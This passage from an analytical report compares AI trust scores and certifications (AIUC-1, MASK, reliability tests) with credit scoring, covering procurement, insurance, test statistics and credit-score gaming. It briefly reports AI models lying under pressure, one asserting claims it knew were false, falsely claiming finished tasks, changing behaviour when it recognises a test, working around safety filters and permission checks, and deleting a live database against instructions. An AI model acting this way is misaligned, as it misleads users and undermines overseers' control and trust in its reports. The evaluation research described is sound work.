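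The US government has the most explicit rules. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must require the vendor to pay for removing the model if the agency cancels because the vendor broke these rules.

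In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued a memorandum on what evidence agencies should collect. The minimum is an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, user guidance, and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can also ask how the developer trained the model, how it performed in evaluations, what controls apply to it, and whether another company has modified it. OMB gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Under the executive order, OMB must avoid requiring sensitive technical data, such as the model's weights, where practicable.

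These rules create demand for evidence but not for a score. Freddie Mac's 1995 letter specified a type of score that any lender could buy and a benchmark of 660. OMB doesn't specify a test that every vendor must take or a passing score. Each vendor can describe its own evaluations, so an agency with two bids may be unable to compare their results. The "truth-seeking" principle also combines accuracy and honesty, although an agency would need different tests for each.

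Public buyers in the European Union can use voluntary model contract clauses for AI, which a group of purchasing specialists supported by the European Commission updated in 2025. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to manage risks, keep technical documentation and provide an appropriate level of accuracy. The buyer and supplier agree on the details for each system. This suits a single purchase, since a tax office and a hospital care about different errors, but it doesn't produce a score that a third party could use.

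The EU's AI Act might have pushed buyers towards common certificates sooner, but a July amendment delayed its rules for high-risk systems, giving suppliers less reason to hurry. The rules were due to apply in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

### Private buyers and the accountants

Companies that buy business software already ask suppliers for certificates. The usual one in the United States is SOC 2, an auditor's report on how well a supplier protects data. AIUC is trying to enter the market by building on this practice. In October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, announced a joint certification for AI systems and agents. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems,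 according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). According to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026), the certification combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1.

The partnership gives AIUC-1 the outside backing it lacked. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC accredits its own auditors, so calling AIUC-1 a "standard" rests on AIUC's own authority. He adds that AIUC also writes the requirements, runs the tests and sells the insurance. The accountants' professional body has its own reputation to protect and a product that many buyers already request. Fair, Isaac reached customers in a similar way when the credit bureaus began selling its score to lenders who were already buying credit reports.

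There is less evidence of demand from private buyers than of supply. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its AI products had passed AIUC-1 after more than 900 tests. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers companies an audit of their operational controls for the certificate. Limebear says that software vendors "may find" AIUC-1 in buyers' security questionnaires. Each of these organisations sells or holds the certificate. Zeltser advises vendors that requests from buyers would be the clearest reason to get it, then suggests what to do if buyers are not asking for it.

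Numerical scores are even less established. FICO's Trust Scores, for example, cover only FICO's own models, so a bank can't use them to choose between FICO and a competitor.

AIUC-1 may spread faster through platforms than through individual decisions. ElevenLabs says that companies building agents on its platform start with up to 75% of the requirements met. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, certified its agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time configuring the tests. If certification takes customers so little work, a platform could make it nearly automatic, much as Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's software made lenders submit a credit score with each loan. If nearly every customer had a certificate, it would be less useful to buyers comparing those customers.

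### Could insurers act as regulators?

Some supporters of AI insurance want it to reduce harm as well as pay claims. An insurer loses money when its customers cause harm, so it has a reason to find out which precautions work and to require them. Customers who can't operate without insurance will comply. If the precautions reduce losses, premiums fall and more companies can afford the technology.

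CSIS gives examples of something similar happening. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments turned its model codes into law. Car insurers have funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety since 1959, and its crash-test ratings have influenced how manufacturers design cars. Crash-test ratings closely resemble AI trust scores, since an independent body tests a product that thousands of people will use. Insurers can also check the ratings against a large number of real crashes.

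Insurers are mostly refusing AI risks instead of setting conditions for covering them. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal" and attributes it to insurers' lack of information. A customer knows which model it uses, what it uses it for, and whether anybody checks the results, but its insurer usually doesn't. Companies with the riskiest systems therefore have the most reason to buy cover, and companies may become careless once they are insured. A survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market found that their answers about AI rested mainly on opinion, because insurers collect little data on how customers use it.

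Past losses offer little help with pricing. CSIS lists payments and claims ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada owed after its chatbot misled a passenger to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. It attributes them all to AI systems confidently producing false content, but two of its main examples had other causes. Anthropic's settlement concerned pirated books, and criminals used a deepfake to steal $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. The lack of a settled definition is a bigger problem for insurers than the range of amounts. Lenders could build credit scores because they roughly agreed on what a default was, while "an AI loss" can still mean a wrong answer, a copyright claim or a fraud.

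Cyber insurance is the most relevant test of the optimistic argument, and the results were poor. CSIS summarises a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and rarely enforced their own requirements. The insurers also reimbursed ransoms, which may have encouraged more attacks. The market still grew to several billion dollars a year. An insurance market for AI could therefore succeed commercially without making AI systems much safer, and insurers might treat trust scores as a formality.

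Two other insurance scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think worries about whether insurers can cover AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies are already paying some AI claims, and they expect a specialised market to follow. The new products of 2025 and 2026 are evidence that such a market exists, but not yet that it is large. In a survey by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, more than two-thirds of 600 corporate insurance buyers said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI cover. Survey answers are weaker evidence of demand than actual purchases, but these make it less likely that insurers will withdraw permanently.

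To supply the missing information, CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology collect anonymous reports of failures, as NASA does for aviation. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, paid for the report. Insurers could use verification to learn what safeguards a customer has, but they would need a record of losses to learn whether those safeguards matter. To calculate a claim rate, they would also need to know how many systems were in use and for how long.

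### One flaw and a thousand claims

Even an insurer that knew the exact risk of every system could go bankrupt if many of them failed together. Suppose it covers 1,000 deployments for a year, each with a 1% chance of causing one $1 million claim. The insurer expects 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 claims, or $10 million.

If the failures are independent, the number of claims will usually be close to 10. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is

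√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1.

In most years, the insurer would receive between 7 and 13 claims. It would receive more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500, so $20 million would nearly always be enough to pay a year's claims.

Now suppose all 1,000 deployments run the same model, and a single flaw in it is the only cause of claims. The flaw has a 1% chance of appearing in any year and affects every deployment when it does. Each year, the insurer then has a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000 claims, which would cost $1 billion. The average is still 10 claims a year, but the standard deviation is about 99, and $20 million would pay only 2% of that $1 billion.

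Even a small shared risk can make the number of failures vary much more. If each deployment has a 0.9% chance of failing independently, and there is a 0.1% chance that all of them fail together, the average number of failures remains about 10. The standard deviation rises to about 31, ten times what it was when all failures were independent.

A score that gave every deployment a 1% chance of a claim would be well calibrated in all three cases, so the insurer couldn't use it to tell which case applied. The insurer would also need to know which model each customer uses and whether the customer has safeguards that would still work if the model failed. The insurer wouldn't learn of the danger quickly from experience either. With one shared flaw, the chance of ten years without a claim is 0.99¹⁰, about 90%, and after that the insurer might conclude that the score had overstated the risk.

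Real deployments lie between the extremes, because customers give a model different tasks and surround it with different checks. ElevenLabs says that its platform alone runs more than three million voice agents. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. CSIS thinks this makes AI harder to insure than cyber risks, which it says tend to stay within one organisation. But the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which CSIS itself cites, suggests that the difference is smaller, because one faulty update crashed computers around the world. Insurers can accept some shared risk by keeping limits low and spreading their business across several models, though spreading it is difficult when a handful of companies supply most of the models.

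CSIS recommends a government backstop for the largest losses. In one version, which AIUC and others proposed in July 2026, private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars would cover losses above that, and the government would pay only for losses beyond the fund. This would make AI insurance easier to sell, but the private insurers would still need a way to tell good systems from bad ones.

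### How close is any score to becoming a standard?

AIUC-1 combines more of the things that helped the FICO score than any other AI trust score does: published requirements, outside auditors, well-known customers, a link to insurance and, since October, the support of the accountants' professional body. It is still a leading product in a small market, because a developer can sell to the US government without it, and CSIS mentions no insurer outside AIUC's own programme that requires it.

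New laws could help AIUC-1 or split the market. From July 2027 Connecticut may license up to five organisations to verify AI systems, and courts would give their findings some weight as evidence. The state will set the outcomes it wants, but each verifier will develop its own technical criteria, so there could be five certificates with the same legal effect based on different criteria. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would go further and require the largest AI developers to hire a federally licensed verifier to check them every six months. Neither measure sets a common score, although a federal licensing office could later press verifiers to agree on one.

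As credit scores became standard in mortgage lending, the share of loan files that included one grew. The equivalent measure for AI would be the share of software contracts and insurance policies that depend on a particular certificate. The public evidence so far is mostly announcements about individual certified products, which suggests that adoption of AIUC-1 is closer to the stage credit scoring had reached at Fair, Isaac's first sales in the 1950s than to the stage it had reached by Freddie Mac's letter.

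## Can honesty and reliability be scored as default is?

Lenders know within about two years which borrowers paid, and they keep payment records for their own purposes, so the builder of a credit score can check it against millions of outcomes. People who build AI trust scores have mostly had to check them against other tests, human reviewers or the judgement of a second AI model.

A lender can also predict default without knowing what the borrower was thinking. The bankers in Durand's 1941 study cared most about character, but credit scoring avoided having to judge it by predicting a recorded event instead. Anyone who tests an AI system's honesty has to assess what the system represents internally, because honesty depends on it.

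### From TruthfulQA to MASK

AI developers have often treated tests of accuracy as tests of honesty. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA to measure how often a language model gives plausible-sounding misinformation. At first, larger models scored worse because they repeated common misconceptions more often, but scores improved as models grew even larger. Ren and colleagues, who describe this history, argue that such scores mostly measure knowledge. They cite Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude models, which described honesty tests as checks for "accurate and factual information".

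Their own test, MASK, has 1,500 examples. They published 1,000 and kept back 500, so that they could see whether a model had merely learned the published ones. Each example puts the model in a situation where a lie would be useful. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the test's public leaderboard, gives the mix in the private set:

| Situation | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Private instructions give the model facts and push it to tell the user something else | 27% |
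| The situation rewards misstating a widely documented fact | 20.6% |
| The user asks the model to continue a draft that contains a falsehood | 20.6% |
| The user asks for disinformation | 12.4% |
| The model can stand by a falsehood it told earlier | 11% |
| The situation rewards inventing or altering statistics | 8.4% |

The testers run the pressured task once, then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. If the fact has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths, they add two related questions. If the model's answers to these questions vary, they treat it as having no belief. A second AI model reads each answer and records what the first model commits to, treating phrases like "some people say" as no commitment. A program then compares the pressured answer with the neutral ones.

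Among ten leading models in early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The honesty score is 100% minus this share, so a model also gains points by dodging the question or having no steady belief, and one that dodged every question would score 100%. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27 of the 73 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score must have come from evasions and missing beliefs.

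MASK uses prompts that were written adversarially against seven models of the time, to find situations in which those models would lie. Its percentages might still rank models correctly, but they don't measure how often a model lies in ordinary use.

Scores have risen a long way since. Scale Labs lists four models in joint first place on the private set, with scores between 94 and 96, because their margins of error overlap, so the test can no longer separate the best models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model), gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

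The rise has not been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored lower on MASK than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When its instructions called for it, it was more willing to write that aliens built the pyramids or that the moon landing was faked. Its written reasoning showed that it recognised the claims as false and went along because it judged them "low-harm".

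The same document reports a second measure that moved the other way. In an automated audit, two AI investigators carried out about 4,100 investigations of each model, based on about 2,100 scenarios, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was "somewhat more honest" than its predecessors. It invented the contents of files less often and was less likely to say that it had finished a task when it hadn't. The two results are compatible because MASK mostly tests whether a model will lie when somebody pushes it to, while these parts of the audit look for misleading behaviour that nobody asked for. One honesty score could not serve both a hospital that writes its own instructions, which has more to fear from unrequested misleading behaviour, and a member of the public using an unscrupulous company's chatbot, who has more to fear from a model that lies when pushed to.

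Instructions can also raise the score. When Ren and colleagues added a line telling two older Llama models to be honest, the models' scores rose by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. A MASK result therefore applies to a model with a particular set of instructions, and a buyer will usually supply different ones.

### Nobody observes the belief

A sceptic can object that the neutral answers MASK treats as a model's beliefs are just more outputs. A model that gives one answer in a quiz and another in a press release may be playing a role both times, with no belief behind either answer.

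Ren and colleagues accept that researchers dispute whether language models believe anything. They reply that the test depends on consistency, and they show that larger models pass its consistency checks more often. They also asked GPT-4o, after the pressured tasks and outside its assigned role, whether its answers had been truthful. Its replies matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled clearly honest or clearly lying. This makes the labels more plausible, but a model's account of its own lie is also an output. The reasoning Anthropic read in Mythos 5.1 is better evidence, because the model wrote that a claim was false before asserting it.

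In practice, careful readers disagree about which answers are lies. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. An error in about one case in seven hardly matters when one model lies 27% of the time and another 63%. It matters more when the leading models are two percentage points apart, unless the errors affect all of them equally.

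*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found low agreement between MASK's labels and an AI judge that read the whole conversation. The judge often found lies in conversations that MASK had labeled honest, and when the researchers checked by hand, they frequently agreed with the judge. One reason is that MASK checks each answer against a single statement. In one example, the statement is that a church's staff know about rodents in the building, so a response could mislead people about something else and still pass. The researchers add that this matters less for comparing models, which is MASK's main use, than for deciding whether a particular answer was a lie.

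Requests to continue a draft are especially hard to classify. If a user's draft states that George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter, it is unclear whether a model that continues the draft has asserted the claim. MASK's judge recorded no commitment in such a case. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports that Jev, the automated lie detector it tests, counted the continuation as an assertion. Continuations of false drafts made up 11 of Jev's 13 false alarms on this part of MASK.

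Credit scoring has borderline cases too, such as a loan that was once 45 days late. But once the builder has chosen a definition of default, the payment record is enough to classify each loan. With MASK, two judges can read the same transcript and still disagree about how to score it.

### Tests for invented facts

A language model that doesn't know something may make up an answer. AA-Omniscience tests for this with questions on 41 topics, without letting the model look anything up. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer counts as zero. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57 on the public questions, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. It declined less often, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

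The net score can't show this difference. Suppose one model answers 57 questions out of 100 correctly and declines the other 43, while another gets 70 right and 13 wrong and declines 17. Both score 0.57. They are equally good for a quiz player, but for a pharmacist a wrong answer might do as much harm as five right ones do good. On that weighting, the first model still scores 0.57 and the second scores (70 − 5 × 13) / 100 = 0.05. A lender can work out from its accounts what a default costs compared with a good loan, whereas the equal weights in AA-Omniscience aren't based on any customer's losses.

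Testers also have to make their questions harder as models improve. Anthropic tests whether models reject questions based on a false premise. Mythos Preview scored 80% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56.7%. Anthropic had redesigned the test, so these scores aren't comparable with those in earlier system cards, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*.

### Succeeding every time

Reliability looks easier to score, since a tester can often check whether an agent did the job. Most tests of agents report the average success rate, which can give a poor idea of how an agent performs day after day. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent try, its chance of succeeding on all of k tries is pᵏ. At 90% per try, the chance of eight successes in a row is

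0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

The agent would need to succeed 98.7% of the time to have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row. Researchers write the chance of succeeding on all k tries as pass^k. The more familiar pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries, which for this agent is above 99.99% over eight tries. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can run an agent eight times and keep the version that works, but a customer whose refund the agent handles once a month needs it to succeed every time, so pass^k is the relevant measure.

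The formula applies to one task at a time. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but it succeeds on all eight tries for 90% of the tasks. Testers therefore have to repeat each task and count the successes.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming agents published in November, ran each agent five times per task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks on 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. Opus 5.5 also solved more tasks at least once (47 against 36), but Astra solved more tasks on all five runs (15 against 9). Claude Fable 5.1 had the least consistent results on individual tasks of any model, yet its overall score was the steadiest because its good and bad runs averaged out. A company that looked only at the overall score would have mistaken it for the most dependable agent.

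Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability more broadly. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They repeated each task five times, reworded it five ways, changed the format of the data, and made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They summarised the results in twelve measures.

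Over those 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Agents coped well with broken tools but could still fail when somebody reworded the request. Their stated confidence came closer to their true success rate, but on the research tasks they got no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. These reliability levels are out of date because newer models have since appeared, but the *ExpertCrowd-SWE* results suggest that inconsistency persists.

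Test results can themselves be wrong, as Rabanser and colleagues found with the airline tasks. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the original 50 tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the 26 sound tasks, the agents' confidence looked much better judged on the sound ones. Some agents had been confident and right, but the test had marked them wrong.

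### What a clean test record proves

Even a perfect result on a sound test shows less than it seems to. Suppose a system fails on a share p of tasks. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a buyer can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. An agent that handles a million requests a year could fail 3,000 times and still be consistent with that record. The approximation is rough when there are very few tests, but even by the exact formula, an agent that succeeds on all five of its test runs might still fail 45% of the time.

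The rule gives modest guarantees when applied to the certificates now on sale. KPMG's product passed more than 900 tests, and if there were no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.33%. AIUC ran 5,835 tests on ElevenLabs' agents in 14 risk categories. If it divided them evenly, each category had about 417, and agents with a perfect record in one category could still have a failure rate of up to 0.7% for that kind of attack.

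This method cannot measure the risk of rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power also work out in advance how each system can fail and how likely each failure is, but nobody has a comparable list for a language model.

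The 3 ÷ n rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the system's real work. A thousand tests made by rewording 100 situations may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests. Models can also recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs of this affecting Claude Mythos 5.2's choices.

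A lender can't test one applicant a thousand times, but it can look up how thousands of similar applicants behaved. There are far fewer AI models than borrowers, and a scorer can't assume that a new model will fail as older ones did.

### Pass, fail or undecided

Most published scores are single numbers, although a different sample of test cases would give a slightly different one. In *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026) propose reporting a range. The score they study combines accuracy, robustness (how little a model's predictions change when someone disturbs the data) and explainability (how much the predictions depend on stated facts). They draw 2,000 random samples from the test cases, recalculate the score for each, and use the range of the middle 95% of results.

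The system passes if the whole range lies above the required threshold and fails if the whole range lies below it. Otherwise, the result is undecided. In a simulation of an AI agent whose actions go through two separate checks, the combined score was 0.808, with a range from 0.768 to 0.847. The agent would pass at a threshold of 0.75. At 0.80 the result would be undecided, even though the score itself is higher.

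The range comes out wrong if the scorer treats the parts of a score as independent. They usually share the same test cases, so an easy sample flatters all of them at once. For two equally uncertain parts whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the correct range is wider than the independent one by a factor of

√(1 + ρ).

In an example with two models that judge loans, ρ was 0.712. The factor is √1.712 ≈ 1.31, so the range that assumes independence is about 24% too narrow. In the agent simulation, it was 11% too narrow. But for single loan models, Sokolov and colleagues found that assuming independence usually made the range slightly too wide, by up to about 3%.

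The averaging rule made far more difference. One of the models they scored was itself a small credit-scoring model, a logistic regression built on a well-known set of German loans. They combined the same three measurements from the same 300 test loans in four ways. The last column applies an invented pass mark of 0.60:

| Way of combining | Score | 95% range | Result at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.631 | 0.603–0.661 | Pass |
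| Geometric mean, which punishes a weak part | 0.535 | 0.492–0.567 | Fail |
| Root mean square, which rewards a strong part | 0.699 | 0.678–0.725 | Pass |
| Distance from an ideal and a worst case | 0.380 | 0.357–0.406 | Fail |

All four results are decisive, so the ranges don't show that the verdict depends on the choice of formula. A second model did better than the first under all four formulas, so the ranking held in this case even though the numbers had no fixed meaning. A buyer comparing two products might not be misled, but a regulator that required "at least 0.60" without naming the formula would not have set a definite standard.

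### What one number hides

Credit scores also combine many facts into one number, but outcome data determines how much each fact counts. Payment history makes up about 35% of a FICO score's predictive accuracy because people who have paid late default more often. Rabanser and colleagues give consistency, robustness and predictability a third each in their overall score. They call their choices subjective and advise users to look at the separate measures. They had little basis for choosing better weights without a record of which weakness causes the most harm.

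Their safety score, which they report separately, illustrates what an average can conceal. It equals

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity),

where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits serious violations in 1%. The scale also makes a serious violation only four times as bad as a minor one. Real losses vary much more than that. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so the average says little about the cases an insurer worries about most.

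A single number can also stay the same while something important gets worse. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. After a month of overnight updates, its accuracy is stable, but its explanations have become useless to the doctors who must talk to families. Ferrario favours monitoring such systems with a combined "trustworthiness level" alongside a documented list of separate requirements. Without the list, a small gain elsewhere could cancel out the loss of useful explanations.

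### The missing outcome data

Checking an AI trust score the way lenders check a credit score would require data on many deployments at two points in time. The first set would include the score, the model version, what the customer used it for and whether a person reviewed its work. The second, collected perhaps a year later, would include how many tasks the system had done, how many went wrong and what the failures cost.

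The record has to include whether a person reviewed the agent's work, because the same score implies different outcomes with and without review. If an agent gets 10% of tasks wrong, a reviewer who catches nine in ten of those errors reduces the share of tasks that end badly from 10% to 1%. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person.

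Different parties hold pieces of this record. Developers can count both failures and uses of their own systems. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, for example, fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs showed the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with permission checks switched off. This figure is closer to a default rate than any test score is, but it covers only use inside one company and counts only what the monitors caught. Customers know whether a refund or diagnosis turned out to be correct, but they rarely publish this information. Insurers see the cost of failures but have paid few claims so far. The press reports only striking failures, such as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database against instructions.

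The published checks on the leading scores don't provide such data. Ren and colleagues compared MASK with human labels and with models' own admissions. They also found that models that prefer honest actions in hypothetical choices lie less on MASK, with a correlation of about 0.5, but this compares one test with another. Rabanser and colleagues cite real incidents as a reason to measure reliability but don't test whether their score would have predicted those incidents. AIUC-1 offers the most direct way to get an answer because its certificate comes with insurance, but the first policy dates only from February 2026.

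*Lies We Can See* (2026) compared MASK scores with behaviour outside the test, though still in a laboratory. Twelve models played a social game in which one player secretly works against the others. The paper predicted that more honest models would win less often in that role. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored high on MASK but won about as often as the average model. The paper does not claim that MASK predicts success at deceiving in the game. Twelve models couldn't have settled much either way, and a model can be good at deception in a game without being inclined to deceive its users.

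A useful first check, whether certified deployments lead to fewer claims, would need much less data than a credit bureau holds. Suppose 2% of uncertified deployments lead to a claim each year and certification is supposed to halve that rate. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, about 2,300 deployments in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Building a full scorecard from outcomes would take far more. The FDIC gives 1,000 bad cases as a usual minimum for credit. If AI scorers needed as many and 1% of deployments failed each year, they would have to follow 100,000 deployments for a year.

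Both figures assume that deployments fail independently. If one flaw in a shared model causes 500 claims, they provide about as much evidence as a single failure. Companies that seek a certificate may also already be more careful than others, so a lower claim rate would not prove that the certificate measured anything. Lenders have a related problem because they never see whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

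Scorers would also need to agree on what counts as a failure, and some candidates are much more like a missed payment than others. In the airline tests, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would show up in a company's accounts. An agent's claim that it has finished a job is also easy to check against the record of what it did. A scorer could predict either kind of failure without deciding what the agent believed. Reliability in this kind of routine work could plausibly be scored as default is, once customers agree to share their records. The score would cover only the part of honesty that can be checked against those records.

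## How were credit scores gamed, and did they become less accurate?

People manipulated credit scores even though these scores have the outcome data that AI trust scores lack. Once lenders based interest rates on credit scores, a few dozen extra points could save a mortgage borrower thousands of dollars.

People can raise their scores without gaming them. Someone who sets up automatic payments and stops missing due dates, for example, gets a higher score and also becomes a better risk. At a 2008 hearing of the House Committee on Financial Services, *What Borrowers Need to Know About Credit Scoring Models and Credit Scores*, Representative Gresham Barrett argued that the acts that earn a high score are basically sound financial behaviour. This is mostly true, and it is one of the strengths of credit scores.

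Gaming raises the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. On the invented scale used earlier, a score of 580 implies a default rate of 6.3% and a score of 620 implies 1.6%. If a borrower climbs from 580 to 620 by paying to become an authorized user on a stranger's credit card, their default risk is still 6.3%, whereas two years of on-time payments may have lowered it to 1.6%.

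Some cases fall in between. If a man pays off his credit card with a loan from his brother, his lower card balance raises his score, but he owes as much as before. A scorer can't judge this from one person's file. It would have to find people who did the same and check whether they default more often than others with the same score.

How much gaming harms a lender depends on how common it is. Out of 1,000 ordinary borrowers at 620, about 16 will default. If 50 people who belong at 580 game their scores up to 620, about three more will default, and the group's default rate rises from 1.6% to 1.9%. If 1,000 do so instead, the rate rises to 3.9%.

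### Renting a place on a stranger's card

An authorised user can use a cardholder's account but is not liable for the debt. Parents often add their children this way. The credit bureau copies the account's whole history into the user's file, including the years before the user joined. In 2007 companies began to sell this benefit to strangers, a practice that became known as "piggybacking". The customer paid a fee, which the company shared with the cardholder, but never received a card or an account number.

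The loophole came from a rule meant to help married women. Before the mid-1970s, lenders often reported a couple's accounts to the bureaus in the husband's name alone, which left the wife without a credit history. Regulation B has since required lenders to report accounts that a spouse is authorised to use and to consider them when the spouse applies for credit. Most lenders reported all authorised users the same way, so a scorer couldn't tell a cardholder's wife from a stranger who had paid to be added to the account.

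In *Credit Where None is Due?* (2010), the Federal Reserve economists Avery, Brevoort and Canner estimated how much a rented account could change a person's credit score. They took about 232,000 credit files from 2003 and added to each one a 16-year-old account with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. They measured the effect with a score that Federal Reserve staff had built to imitate commercial ones. This score is a percentile, so a gain of ten means overtaking a tenth of the population, not ten FICO points.

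The average gain was 6.9 percentile points. People with at most two accounts of their own rose from an average percentile of 44.6 to 64.0, and people whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers moved up to "near-prime", the next category, including nearly half of those with at most two accounts but only 7.9% of those with two or more recent late payments. A rented account therefore helped people with a bad recent record least, although they have the most reason to pay for help.

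These figures are close to an upper bound, because the economists chose an unusually old account with an unusually high credit limit. American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update* reported that joining a better payer's account could add as much as 400 points under older versions of the FICO score. That is most of the scale, so it can only describe extreme cases, and the economists' averages are a better guide to the overall effect.

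Ordinary authorised-user accounts carry a little useful information. More than a third of the people in the sample had at least one, but when the economists rebuilt their score without these accounts, its Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic fell only from 57.1 to 57.0. A scorer could therefore have dropped the accounts with almost no loss of overall ranking power, though the loss was larger for people with few accounts of their own. This result doesn't measure how much damage renting did, because the files date from before the rental companies appeared.

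Nobody knows how many people rented accounts. Avery and colleagues thought it would be difficult or impossible to identify these people from bureau records. They mention a 2007 study by the rating agency Fitch, which found authorised-user accounts in the files of borrowers who defaulted on their mortgages despite high FICO scores. Since a third of all borrowers had such accounts, finding them in defaulters' files is weak evidence of renting.

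### FICO's fix and partial retreat

Inman (2007) reported on 5 June that Fair Isaac would ignore authorised-user accounts in FICO 08, the next version of its score. Fair Isaac said its research showed that the new formula would predict better than the old one even without those accounts. This is plausible given the economists' results, but the change would also have penalised honest users, who the company later said numbered more than 50 million.

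Fair Isaac reversed the decision a year later. Thomas Quinn, one of its vice-presidents, told the House Committee on Financial Services in July 2008 that the company had consulted the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and would keep the accounts. Two days after the hearing, Fair Isaac (2008) announced a patent-pending method that would count genuine authorised users while "materially reducing" the effect of tampering. The company called this a breakthrough, but it also noted that the law requires lenders to consider accounts that both spouses may use, which was probably the more pressing reason for the reversal.

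Fair Isaac didn't explain how the method works. According to Microblink's *Credit Piggybacking*, a glossary entry from a company that sells identity checks, many scores now give an authorised-user account less weight if the user and the cardholder share neither a surname nor an address. Such a rule would discount the accounts of most strangers, but also that of a daughter who has moved out and taken her spouse's surname. A scorer that can't observe the relationship will miss some strangers and discount some relatives. Since older versions of the FICO score stayed in use, the fix protected only the lenders that switched.

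### Credit repair and invented identities

Credit repair firms charge people to raise their scores. Some of what they do is legitimate, such as disputing mistakes in a credit file, which anyone can do for free. In 1996 Congress passed the Credit Repair Organizations Act, which bars these firms from misleading customers and from charging them before doing the work.

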